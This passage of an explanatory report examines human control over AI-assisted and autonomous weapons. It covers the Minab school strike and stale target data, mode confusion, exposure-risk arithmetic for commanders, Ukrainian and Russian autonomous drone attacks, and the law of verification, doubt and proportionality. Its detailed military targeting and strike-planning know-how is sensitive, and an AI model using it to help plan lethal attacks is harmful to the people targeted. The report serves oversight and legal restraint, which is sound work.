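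Crews also have to know before launch what the weapon will do if the link fails. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the ten drones that attacked near Bakhmut had lost their communications link, and from then on nobody could check what they were doing.

### Out-of-date target data

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described the causes in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

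The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database. Analysts looked at the building again in later years, but nobody updated the database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The old record, which classed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, went into Maven with the other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day of the war.

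There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. It processed a false record, which appears on screen with a name, a category and coordinates, just as an accurate one does. It isn't clear why some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it isn't responsible for identifying such deficiencies. The company has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. The function should help, but crews may now expect it to catch every error.

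An operator can check a record by finding out when the newest image was taken and when a person last confirmed what the building was for. The operator can then compare a recent image with the record and look for anything that doesn't fit, such as playground markings inside a naval base. Operators should also know which databases feed their software and which don't, because a database the software doesn't use may contain a warning.

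All of this takes time, and Maven had helped the staff cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. Old records will also remain common for a while. The system meant to replace the target database is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

The account of Minab relies on officials who spoke anonymously. In October 2026 the Pentagon intended to withhold its own report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

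### Confusion about the mode

Some weapons have one mode that waits for approval and another that fires unless someone objects, and the display looks almost the same in both. An operator who thinks the weapon is waiting for approval will take time to study a doubtful target. If the weapon is in the second mode, it will fire while the operator is still thinking.

Puscas cites preliminary studies of car crashes in which drivers believed the car was more automated than it was at that moment. The danger was greatest around the step between partial and high automation, where the car does so much that drivers assume it does everything. Weapon crews can likewise expect the machine to act when it won't, or to wait when it will act. They may have very little time to notice the mistake. Patriot missile crews in 2003 had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice.

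Designers can help by displaying the mode prominently and helping operators switch to manual control. The crew should also say aloud what the weapon will do in the next minute if nobody touches anything. They should do this at every handover, after every restart and whenever the link returns, since the mode may have changed while nobody was watching.

### Updates and learning after deployment

Most AI systems are static, meaning they learn from fixed data and then stop, but they still change whenever someone installs an update. Retraining a recogniser to find a new launcher can change how it classifies every other vehicle, so a version that is better on average may be worse at telling buses from troop carriers. The screen looks the same after the update, but habits the crew learned on the old version may now be wrong.

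The first check is to confirm that the version number matches the one the crew trained on. The second is to run the new version on recorded footage the crew knows well and compare its flags with the old version's. An hour of this would reveal many of the larger changes, though not the rare ones.

Some systems are designed to keep learning in use. Their goal stays the same, but their way of reaching it changes, as when a gun learns to aim further ahead of a moving vehicle. Puscas explains that this is hard to teach because even developers struggle to follow the changes, and because the system will learn different things in the field from what it learned during training, so instructors have no fixed behaviour to show. Two weapons that start out identical could develop different faults when used in neighbouring valleys. An enemy could also use deception to influence what the weapons learn.

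Homeland Security News Wire gives no example of a weapon that has adapted to battlefield data in this way, and notes that the recent Ukrainian cases did not involve it. Updates are probably the more pressing problem for today's crews. If a weapon does learn in use, its operators need a fixed set of test footage to run at regular intervals and a way to restore the approved version.

### The operating envelope and the one-page sheet

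A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which it has been tested and approved. These include the type of target, the terrain, the light and weather, the height and angle of the camera, the amount of jamming and the software version. Combinations of conditions matter too, because testers may have tried the target-recognition software in snow and at night but never in snow at night. The software may still work outside the envelope, but nobody has evidence that it does.

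The software often can't detect that it has left the envelope, as with the Air Force's missile finder. People therefore have to keep track, and they need the limits in a form they can use in a vehicle at four in the morning. A single page is about right. For an imaginary launcher recogniser, it might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | 4.2; this sheet is void after any update |
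| Targets | Four types of rocket launcher; no other vehicles |
| Conditions | Daylight, no snow or fog, 500 to 1,500 metres up, camera 30 to 60 degrees below the horizon |
| Errors in testing | Missed 5% of launchers and flagged 2% of civilian vehicles, on open farmland |
| Flags to expect | About half right if 20 vehicles in 1,000 are launchers; one in five if 5 are |
| Scores | In the farmland test, 7 in 10 flags with a score above 90% were right |
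| Known lookalikes | Timber lorries, buses with roof racks, inflatable decoys |
| Stored data | Map from January; no access to other intelligence databases |
| Lost link | Breaks off the attack after 20 seconds |
| Learning in use | None |
| Outside these limits | Treat flags as leads only and call the commander |

The sheet's lines on errors and flags belong together, because the line on errors would mislead on its own. The testers are a better choice than the maker to write the sheet. An expert whom Puscas interviewed observed that engineers tend to highlight where a system works best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses. Crews should be able to add lookalikes as they find them. Experiments can test whether reading about a system's limits makes people catch more errors.

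### How much technical understanding is enough?

A limitations sheet describes what goes wrong but leaves out most of the reasons. Some researchers want operators to see the reasons for the software's outputs as well. If the display highlighted the roof rack as the reason for a flag, the operator could see at once that the reason was bad. The field of *explainable AI* tries to produce such reasons. LIME, a popular method, changes small parts of the input, measures how the output changes, and lists the features that mattered most.

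Puscas reports studies in which people performed better when the display showed how uncertain the system was, including when they had to take over from it. Explanations can also help after an engagement, when a crew has time to work out why the software made the choice it did and to correct its understanding of how the system behaves.

But explanations can mislead. According to Puscas, they can reinforce a mistaken idea of how the system works, overwhelm people with detail, mean different things to different users, or persuade someone to accept a result that needed another check. Most make sense only to machine-learning specialists. LIME is sometimes unreliable, so it could give an operator a clear but false reason for a false alarm. Reading explanations also adds to a crew's workload when they have the least time to spare. Much of this evidence comes from reviews of civilian research and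 interviews with experts, and Puscas calls for far more research on weapons. Explanations look more useful in training and in reviews than in the last seconds before a strike.

Another answer is to give the software a narrow job. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force official Cropsey argues that when AI has a narrow use, operators keep "a fairly good intuition" of what its results should look like and can check its work. Someone who has looked for launchers for ten years can judge a program that recognises them, but nobody has that kind of intuition about a program that ranks a thousand targets of every type across a whole country.

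### Training people as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, thinks that people who use opaque AI need, above all, to be familiar with how the system behaves, and that transparency is the wrong goal. Military dogs are opaque too, and sometimes disobey, yet their handlers work with them safely because they have learned when a particular dog is likely to misbehave. He proposes that people who use opaque AI should likewise be "handlers" and not "users".

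Under the proposal, handlers would begin their own training while engineers were still training the AI. They would see the data it learned from, watch its mistakes and how the engineers corrected them, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to "take off the leash", and would be accountable for the result. Afterwards they would help to diagnose faults and have a say in any retraining. Wood expects this to give them reliable gut feelings, which are quicker to consult than explanations.

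The case for having operators try to break the system is convincing. An operator who has spent a day fooling a recogniser with tarpaulins and ladders will remember its weaknesses better than one who has read a list of them. Someone who has seen it fail each time the terrain changed is less likely to trust it in a new place.

The rest is harder to accept, and Wood admits several of the difficulties. He offers only a sketch, with no test of whether handlers catch more errors than other operators. Unlike dogs, networked weapons can all make the same mistake at once. AI fails because of bad data, programming errors or electronic attack rather than fear or excitement, so its handlers have to learn quite different warning signs. Handlers may also grow too attached. Wood recalls a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. He also concedes that the comparison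 with a familiar animal could encourage unwarranted trust, and that even dog owners need some technical knowledge to predict behaviour well.

Other problems are practical. A dog handler sees the result of almost every command straight away, but a drone operator may never learn whether the vehicle under the trees was a launcher. Without that feedback, operators can become more confident in their gut feelings without becoming more accurate. An overnight update can also replace the system an operator knew. And armies often buy software that a company trained years earlier, for weapons they want in the thousands, so most operators can't have been present for the training. They could still spend a day or two trying to break each new release before it reaches their unit.

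Wood's emphasis on predicting behaviour suggests a way to decide how much understanding is enough. An instructor could show a crew footage from a place they haven't seen, ask them to mark where the software will go wrong, and then run the software on it. A crew that predicts most of the errors knows enough to supervise the system in similar places, even if none of them can explain how a neural network works.

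## What commanders must judge before activating a system

Operators can use their knowledge of how a recogniser fails only while they can observe the system and intervene. Jamming, distance and speed often prevent one or both. The commander's decision to activate the weapon is then the last human judgement.

Losing the link matters less if a person has already chosen the target. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul* ("The killer 'Wasps' and 'Bumblebees' that scared the Kremlin") relays a New York Times account of a Ukrainian pilot who was attacking a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses. He looked at the building, selected it as the target and pressed a button to hand control to the software. The link dropped on the way in, so nobody could have stopped the drone after that, and it finished the attack.

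An operator may lose contact with an autonomous weapon before anyone has looked at the target. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, takes the view that an attack, in the legal sense, starts at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers anyone in its area who fits its target profile. If so, the commander has to apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to everything the weapon might do until it stops. On a rival interpretation, an attack starts when the weapon detects or selects a target, which could be at a time when no person is deciding anything.

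Commanders therefore need different practice from operators, who learn to judge a picture on a screen. A commander has to use a map, a traffic count and a weather forecast to estimate what a machine will encounter over the next hour, and then act on that estimate.

### The decision step by step

Suppose the brigade hunting a rocket launcher near a village can't use its usual munition because of heavy jamming. It has an autonomous munition that flies to a set area, searches it and attacks any launcher it finds, with no communication link after take-off.

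The commander first considers which types of target the system will attack. A rocket launcher is military whoever is driving it, but a lorry may switch from military to civilian use within hours. If the weapon will be out of contact, the safest targets are those whose status can't change during the flight. Each additional target type also adds to the objects the system could mistake for a target.

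The area should cover the places where the launcher could plausibly be and leave out the village. The commander also has to check the route, since a drone can crash on the way, and ask how the weapon will stay inside the area if the enemy jams satellite navigation.

How long the weapon may search depends on how long the facts behind the plan will stay true. If the school closes at three and children walk home through the fields, the weapon must stop searching before then. That time runs from the last good look at the area, not from launch. If the image is two hours old at launch and the flight takes forty minutes, the plan will rely on information almost three hours old by the end.

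"Light traffic" is too vague a description of civilian presence for a commander to use. The commander needs numbers, such as how many civilian vehicles cross the area between one and two o'clock on a weekday and how many people they usually carry. The intelligence staff may have to count them on old drone footage.

The commander then checks the operating envelope by comparing the conditions in which the weapon was tested with the forecast for the whole flight. Fog that arrives half an hour into the flight will affect a weapon that nobody can call back.

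A weapon that operators cannot contact after launch needs two kinds of abort criteria. Before launch, the commander decides which facts would cancel the mission, such as a wedding party in the village or a lost drone feed. After launch, only the weapon's own rules can end the mission, so the commander must know in advance what it does if it loses track of its position or finds no target, and where it will come down.

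Finally, the commander has to name the person who will supervise the weapon and establish what that person can stop. In this case nobody can stop anything. Where a link exists, delays can still prevent intervention. If the video arrives four seconds late and the weapon dives in three, the supervisor can only witness the attack. The number of weapons matters too. RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* ("Ukrainian drones got a 'Terminator' mode") describes ALITA, an air defence system in development with 64 interceptors that fly at up to 450 kilometres an hour. Two people would run it, and an operator would give the final command to strike. In a mass raid, they might have very little time for each interceptor. The Cipher Brief recommends that each type of mission have a short written statement of where people sit in the process, why, and what trade-offs the force accepts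 in speed, survivability and escalation risk. A commander could check the day's plan against it.

### How exposure adds up

Suppose the munition's software has a false-alarm rate of 2%, and twenty civilian vehicles will pass through the search area during the mission. Nobody can veto a mistake, so assume that every false alarm leads to an attack. Each vehicle then has a 98% chance of getting through safely. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one vehicle doesn't change the chance of a mistake about the next, the chance that all twenty get through is 0.98 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 67%. So the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is about 33%. In general:

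chance of at least one wrongful engagement = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Here f is the false-alarm rate and n is the number of civilian vehicles. A 2% false-alarm rate means a 2% risk for the whole mission only if a single civilian vehicle passes, though it's easy to mistake the rate for the mission's risk.

The commander can't quickly change the system's error rate per vehicle (f), but can change the number of vehicles it encounters (n). If traffic is spread evenly, halving both the area and the time cuts that number from twenty to five, and the risk of an error falls to about 10%. To keep the risk below 5%, the commander could limit the area and time so that the system encounters no more than two vehicles.

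Smaller missions are also less likely to find the launcher. If it could be anywhere in the area at any time, searching a quarter as much cuts the chance of finding it to about a quarter. If the brigade then flies four of the smaller missions to compensate, it exposes twenty vehicles again and the total risk returns to 33%. Smaller missions are a real improvement only when the commander knows something about where the launcher is likely to be, or about where and when civilians are absent. Commanders also need to add up the risk over a week, because each mission can look acceptable by itself.

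Real errors cluster, which the independence assumption leaves out. If all twenty vehicles are the same model of bus, on the same road in the same light, the software might get every one right or every one wrong. In that extreme case, the chance of any false alarm is only 2%, but a mission with one would have twenty. The average is still 0.4 false alarms per mission, the same as if the errors were independent. Ten drones with identical software could hit ten buses, while a single munition can hit only one.

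Conditions can also raise the risk across a whole mission. If fog raises the false-alarm rate to 10%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 88% with twenty vehicles and 41% with five. Decoys can also raise the false-alarm rate. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, by the ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina, warns that bias in the training data could lead to repeated mistakes about the same kind of person or vehicle.

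The formula also counts vehicles, not the people in them, and leaves out bystanders killed when the weapon hits a real launcher, so the commander has to judge proportionality separately.

### Limits on the weapon, the environment and the interaction

Boulanin and colleagues sort safeguards into three types and recommend combining them. Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, task, area, operating time and warhead effects, and include ways to deactivate it. Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon, either by using it only where there are no civilians or by keeping them out during the operation. Controls on human-machine interaction let someone supervise the weapon and intervene.

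Environmental controls can lower n without making the launcher harder to find, though commanders may be tempted to rely on the first type because they can set it alone. If the brigade could close the road for forty minutes, almost no civilian vehicles would enter the area, and the munition could still search all of it. However, an attacker rarely controls roads on the enemy's side, and any warning to the villagers would also alert the launcher's crew.

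The third type, supervision, requires a working link to the operator. A commander who gives up supervision should therefore tighten the other two, and not reuse the area and hours that were acceptable when an operator could break off the attack.

### Advance control planning

To set these limits well, commanders need experience of how the weapon behaves, and they can't gain it on the day they activate the system. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes *advance control planning*, in which commanders work with a system in development, simulation, exercises and trials before they use it. The result is an "advance control directive", an explicit agreement about what the system may do later, when events may be too fast or too slow for a person to follow.

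The idea comes from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would likewise deliberate carefully in advance, with experts, and accept responsibility for what follows.

Simulations can run slower or faster than real time. A cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds can run slowly enough for a commander to examine each decision, and weeks of undersea surveillance can run fast enough to hold someone's attention. Simulating a swarm many times at high speed, with different hazards, can show how much the results vary. The brigade's commander could simulate the launcher mission a hundred times, with different traffic and weather, before drawing a real search area.

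Devitt lists five skills that commanders need on top of the traditional ones:

- reasoning about complex hypothetical situations
- knowing what the system can do, how it reasons and when it halts
- conveying intent to machines and interpreting their status reports and confidence measures
- understanding how human and machine actions set each other off
- reasoning with probabilities.

The exposure example is an exercise in the last of these. She wants assessors to examine the skills in training and in reviews after operations, but lets each country decide how much training is enough.

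The planning also has to cover inaction. For example, before an autonomous vessel sails on a secret patrol, someone has to decide whether it should reveal its position to help if it passes a stranded boat full of the commander's fellow citizens.

Devitt offers a method but no trial of whether it improves commanders' decisions, and the medical precedent is discouraging. She cites extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and the discussions can't cover every combination of illness and treatment. She replies that people can restrict machines to a few functions, and that a machine won't revise what they agreed. The first point is sound, but the second doesn't help much, because a weapon that follows the old plan exactly is dangerous if circumstances have changed.

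Defina's position is stricter. She argues that human input at earlier stages can't substitute for control at the point of use, including during a specific attack, and that some systems may therefore have to work at human speed. She and Devitt disagree about weapons that nobody can supervise, but both call for knowledge of where the weapon will be used. Devitt says that commanders can't truly consent to a directive unless they have all the relevant facts about the particular deployment, and Defina wants training to cover both the weapon and the place of use. Neither would accept a general permission signed in advance for use anywhere in the country. The rehearsals can take place months ahead, but the commander has to recheck the assumptions just before activation.

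### Two accounts from Ukraine

In 2026, the press reported two cases in which drones apparently attacked with no control link. Both depend heavily on Ukrainian sources.

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made public the earlier attack, near Bakhmut and the neighbouring town of Chasiv Yar. Its source, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, says the quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes before switching to a self-targeting "Terminator" mode. He says the lack of a link was planned and that nobody could see any video.

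Piloted drones later surveyed the place and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", as Tom's Hardware quotes him. 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* ("An autonomous Ukrainian drone secretly destroyed Russian soldiers") points out that nobody has published footage or other direct proof. The claim that the drones killed these men is therefore inferred from the survey, and other weapons were also killing people on that battlefield. The survey also couldn't establish what else the drones had attacked and missed. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed.

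Kokhanovskyy calls it a one-off. RBC-Ukraine, citing the technology site Ars Technica, attributes this to Ukraine's ban on AI in the final stage of an attack, the risk of hitting civilians or friendly troops, and the very complex planning required. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, an officer in a Ukrainian drone unit, told reporters that his side does not use drones that choose and strike targets without an operator. Yet Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, said that Ukraine had spent months testing a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA* ("Russia tests AI drones in Ukraine") reports him as saying that the tests caused no civilian casualties. It isn't clear how the tests fit with the ban.

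The second case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times investigated it, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence. Ukrainian officials and investigators say that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's link. Each carried a small Nvidia computer whose data was unencrypted, so the investigators could examine the terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object to attack.

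On this account, people chose the petrol station and the software was to choose the aim point, probably a propane tank. On the way, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

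Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the reporters' photographs were its own, but those computers came from two other drones. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. Whether that drone was "fully autonomous" is also debatable, because it depends on whether the target was the station, which people chose, or the tank.

If the account is right, the software didn't mistake a civilian for a target, so a false-alarm rate would not have helped the Russian commander foresee these deaths. The danger came from sending an experimental drone past an apartment building to a petrol station, and the commander could have seen it on a map. The city has since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around its propane tanks to confuse image recognition, so a commander who relied on last month's test results would now be sending the drone against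 targets that look different from those in the tests.

### Can a commander foresee enough?

Critics object that no commander can predict autonomous weapons well enough to take lawful responsibility for them. Boulanin and colleagues note that even a weapon with fixed rules is hard to predict, because its effects depend on who is nearby when it fires. Software that learns from its surroundings is even harder to predict. Homeland Security News Wire argues that certification may mean less and less as such a system keeps learning, because testers approved only the version they tested.

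The usual reply is that commanders don't have to predict each choice the weapon makes. They need what Boulanin and colleagues call "reasonable certainty" about its effects, and tight limits can provide that. If a weapon spends half an hour searching a patch of open sea where the only ships are enemy warships, the commander doesn't need to know which one it will select. Experts at the 2019 workshop behind their study disagreed about whether better technology will one day allow looser limits, but both sides accepted that, in practice, users need controls of all three types.

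Limits on an autonomous weapon guard against its errors only if they hold when the software fails. A battery that lasts forty minutes will end the flight whatever the target-recognition software does. An instruction to attack only launchers depends on that software, and a boundary that relies on satellite navigation may fail under jamming. The commander should therefore assume that the software will identify the worst possible object in the area as a target, and consider what would happen. The consequences may be acceptable on the open sea but probably aren't beside a village with a bus route. If no smaller area or shorter flight would make them acceptable, the commander should not launch the weapon.

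## Recognising and refusing an unlawful or unethical engagement

No commander can foresee everything that will happen after an autonomous weapon is activated. A launcher may move next to a school, an ambulance may pull up, or a crew may climb out with their hands raised. An operator who can still stop the weapon then has to apply the law of targeting to a picture on a screen, sometimes in less than a minute.

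### Questions to ask at the console

Three articles of Additional Protocol I contain most of what the operator needs. Article 57 sets out the precautions described earlier, including the duties to verify the target and to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack. Verification includes checking that the target has no special protection, as medical units do. Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if that person's status is in doubt. Under Article 52, if they doubt whether the enemy is using a normally civilian place, such as a house, school or place of worship, for military action, they must presume that it isn't.

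An operator can remember these rules as four questions:

| Rule | Question | Signs to look for | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (Article 57) | What, apart from the software's label, shows that this is a military target? | No other evidence; an old image or record; a known lookalike | Get another source or another look |
| Doubt (Articles 50 and 52) | Does anything point to civilian use? | Children, shopping, a queue, ordinary comings and goings; sources that disagree | Treat as civilian unless something settles the doubt |
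| Special protection (Article 57) | Could this be medical? | Stretchers, ambulances, a red cross or red crescent, an entry on the list of protected sites | Stop and refer to the commander |
| Cancelling or suspending (Article 57) | What has changed since someone last checked? | The target moves, people arrive, the crew surrenders | Break off, then report |

A clinic keeps its protection even if it displays no emblem, so the absence of a red cross proves nothing.

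How much checking is "feasible" depends on the circumstances. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it took the word to mean what is practicable at the time, allowing for humanitarian and military considerations. On that reading, a crew with time to spare and a second drone must check more than a crew without them. Commanders also have a duty to take care in choosing the means of attack. This should include asking whether a given target needs a system that leaves the operator only ten seconds, so that a fast system does not become an excuse for checking less.

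Britain also declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack binds only people with the authority and the practical possibility to do it. On this view, an operator who has a stop button but needs an officer's permission to press it may have no legal duty to act, even if they see a mistake happening. Commanders can fix this by giving operators written authority to stop any engagement. Bruun and colleagues found that states also disagree about how far in advance users can fulfil their legal duties, so it is unsettled whether a check at the planning stage can replace one just before the strike.

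### How much doubt is enough?

In 2023, the US Department of Defense reversed its position on whether to presume that a target is civilian in cases of doubt. Its Law of War Manual, first published in 2015, had rejected any such presumption, partly because the department feared that enemies would exploit it by hiding among civilians. According to Lawfare, Army lawyers likewise taught in their legal deskbook that the United States did not apply the presumption to objects as a matter of law, and that commanders should judge every target in good faith on the information they had. The 2023 revision requires commanders and other decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

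In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series (2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at the US military academy at West Point, criticise the change. They object that the Protocol's rules apply only when there is doubt, whereas American soldiers must now start by assuming that everything around them is civilian. They also ask whether anyone tested the presumption in realistic training to see if it causes undue hesitation. A second post in the series welcomes the change as correcting a misstatement of international law.

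Other countries interpret the presumption differently. Britain applies it only when there is "substantial doubt". Norway weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking, and Denmark's manual has a section on when the presumption doesn't apply. Nasu and Watts consider it unsettled whether customary law contains such a presumption. Two allied crews could therefore watch the same video and start from different assumptions, so instructors in a coalition need to establish which rule each crew will follow.

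None of these rules defines doubt as a percentage, so an operator can't read it off a confidence score. Nasu and Watts describe doubt as the result of mixed indications, which is a more practical test. Suppose a vehicle has the outline of a launcher, but two men are unloading groceries from it. The operator has a reason for doubt even if the confidence score is 95%.

### A vehicle beside a clinic

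Because so much depends on context, Bruun and colleagues recommend that states test the rules against specific scenarios. In this invented scenario, an operator-supervised munition is searching the edge of a village for rocket launchers. It shows the operator each intended target for sixty seconds and then attacks unless the operator stops it. Shortly after two in the afternoon, it selects a long vehicle, labelled "rocket launcher, 93%", that is parked four metres from a low building.

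The software has the camera image, the vehicle's coordinates and a stored map that marks the building as a shop. But a clinic moved into the building last month, after shelling destroyed its old premises. The software has no data about the move, the people inside, or why the vehicle is there. The long tubes on the back of the vehicle could be rockets or oxygen cylinders.

An operator who doubts that the system's target is a rocket launcher first pauses the attack, or stops it if the system has no pause. Pausing can be dangerous if the vehicle is about to fire, but nobody can undo a strike. The operator then zooms in to see whether the tubes sit on a mount that can tilt, checks the sheet of known lookalikes, and watches what people are doing. If men in overalls are carrying the cylinders to the door one at a time, the vehicle is a delivery lorry. The operator cancels the attack and reports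 the error so that other crews can add oxygen lorries to their sheets.

If the crew still can't tell oxygen from rockets, it hasn't verified the target, so in practice the result should be the same under each country's rules, even though the rules differ. On Nasu and Watts's reading, Article 52's presumption doesn't cover means of transport, because they aren't normally devoted solely to civilian purposes. A crew bound by the Protocol would therefore have no duty to presume that the vehicle is civilian, although it would still have to verify the target and give the men around the vehicle the benefit of the doubt. An American crew under the 2023 manual would have to presume that the vehicle was protected too.

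Now suppose the tubes tilt upwards, and the vehicle is plainly a launcher. It is a lawful target, but the clinic doesn't lose its protection because the enemy has parked beside it. The Protocol requires defenders to avoid placing military objectives near civilians where feasible, but attackers must still meet their own duties if the defenders breach this rule. The operator should now study the building. A queue at the door, a stretcher or a parked ambulance would show that the map is wrong.

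At this point the operator should escalate, because the commander has to judge whether the harm would be excessive. A useful report is short and starts with what is most urgent: the launcher is confirmed and preparing to fire, a working clinic is four metres away, and about twenty people are within thirty metres. The commander can ask for a smaller warhead or a different angle, wait for the launcher to drive off, or accept the risk. The operator has to look again before resuming, because the scene may have changed while the two were talking.

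Operators should be able to stop an attack without asking anyone when the target is wrong, when they can't identify it in the time available, when someone is surrendering, or when the weapon has gone outside the commander's limits. If they escalate and get no answer, the attack should normally stay stopped. In ship defence, however, a missile that gets through may kill the whole crew, so the commander has to decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers. Operators must also avoid stopping too many attacks. If they reject every target near a building, the enemy will soon learn to park its launchers beside houses.

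### Why proportionality resists automation

Software can help with part of the commander's decision by estimating how many people a strike would kill. If twenty people are within range of the blast and each has a one in five chance of being killed, the expected number of deaths is four. A program can count the people, model the blast and do this calculation faster than a staff officer, although it may miss patients who are indoors.

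The other side of the comparison is the military advantage of destroying the launcher now. That advantage is great if the launcher is loaded and about to fire on a town but small if it is empty and has a broken engine, and the two might look identical from above. The advantage also depends on the commander's plan and on the alternatives. If a gun crew is already covering the only road out, waiting ten minutes carries less risk. Much of this information exists only in people's heads or in conversations that nobody has entered into the system.

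Even with complete information, there is no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded, but reasonable commanders disagree. This also makes the judgement hard to learn from data. Engineers can train a recogniser on photographs of launchers because someone knows which vehicles were launchers, but there is no comparable set of strikes labelled with correct answers. A strike's outcome doesn't show whether the judgement was correct either, since the law concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand.

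Some lawyers reply that the rules on precautions require an analysis but don't require a person to do it, and that future systems may do it as well as people. They have a point about consistency, since a commander may judge the same strike differently when tired. But the experts whom Bruun and colleagues consulted had other reasons for limiting reliance on machines. They said that some rules are addressed specifically to people, and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also cited the Martens Clause, a provision that keeps the principles of humanity and the public conscience in force where treaties have gaps. Better software would not remove these objections. For now, commanders can give a system a fixed limit, such as breaking off if it detects anyone within fifty metres of the target. This is useful, but the commander makes that judgement in advance, without knowing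 about the clinic.

Human judgement can fail badly too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made as a platoon leader in the US Army Rangers in August 2009. His platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

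Ramos nevertheless argues against letting machines make such decisions in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out which from context and behaviour, whereas software only compares pixels with learned patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to misidentify. He also grants that software might have changed the outcome in 2009 by combining his sensor feeds and flagging contradictions.

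That concession matters because his story supports independent checks more than it supports human judgement. Experienced people with good equipment all agreed, and they were wrong. Even when every source agrees, operators should therefore look for evidence that the target is wrong, starting with the positions of their own troops.

### Lawful targets that still trouble the operator

Attacking someone who is clearly surrendering is unlawful, so an operator who sees raised hands or a white flag should stop. But suppose a launcher's crew see the drone and walk away from their vehicle. They haven't surrendered, and retreating soldiers usually remain lawful targets. If the purpose of the mission is to destroy the launcher, however, the operator could wait thirty seconds for them to get clear, then destroy it without killing them. The law may not require the operator to wait, but many operators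 would want to.

The report on the clinic should also mention any children nearby, and the commander must count them among the expected civilian casualties. If the launcher's crew are child soldiers, like the boys in the earlier example, an operator might ask whether striking at night, when the launcher is unattended, would achieve the same result.

A lawful strike can also defeat the purpose of the campaign. *The Roots of Restraint in War* (Terry and McQuinn, ICRC, 2018) discusses "courageous restraint", the practice of holding fire even when the law would allow some civilian casualties. It cites a survey experiment in Afghanistan in which harm to civilians by the NATO-led force increased support for the Taliban, but harm by the Taliban did not increase support for the NATO-led force. A commander trying to win over a village might therefore reject a lawful strike beside its clinic. Operators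 can recognise such cases only if the commander has told them what the mission is for.

An operator with an ethical doubt usually does best to ask for something specific, such as a delay, another angle or a smaller weapon. Rules of engagement generally permit people to fire but don't require it, so an operator can often hold back without disobeying anyone, unless a superior has directly ordered the attack.

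### Unlawful orders and machine recommendations

The ICRC's study of customary law lists a duty to disobey a *manifestly unlawful* order, meaning one whose illegality would be obvious to any ordinary soldier. An order to shoot prisoners is the standard example. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, someone who commits a war crime under orders has a defence only if they were legally bound to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The United States isn't a party to the Statute, but its military courts apply a similar test.

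An order to strike a launcher beside a clinic will rarely be manifestly unlawful, because its legality depends on facts and estimates that the operator may not have. The "manifestly unlawful" standard therefore protects an operator who obeys in a close case much more than one who refuses. Under American military law, soldiers may generally infer that an order is lawful, and an operator who refuses an order may be punished if a court later finds that it was lawful. So obeying is safer for the operator in close cases, where a second opinion would be most useful.

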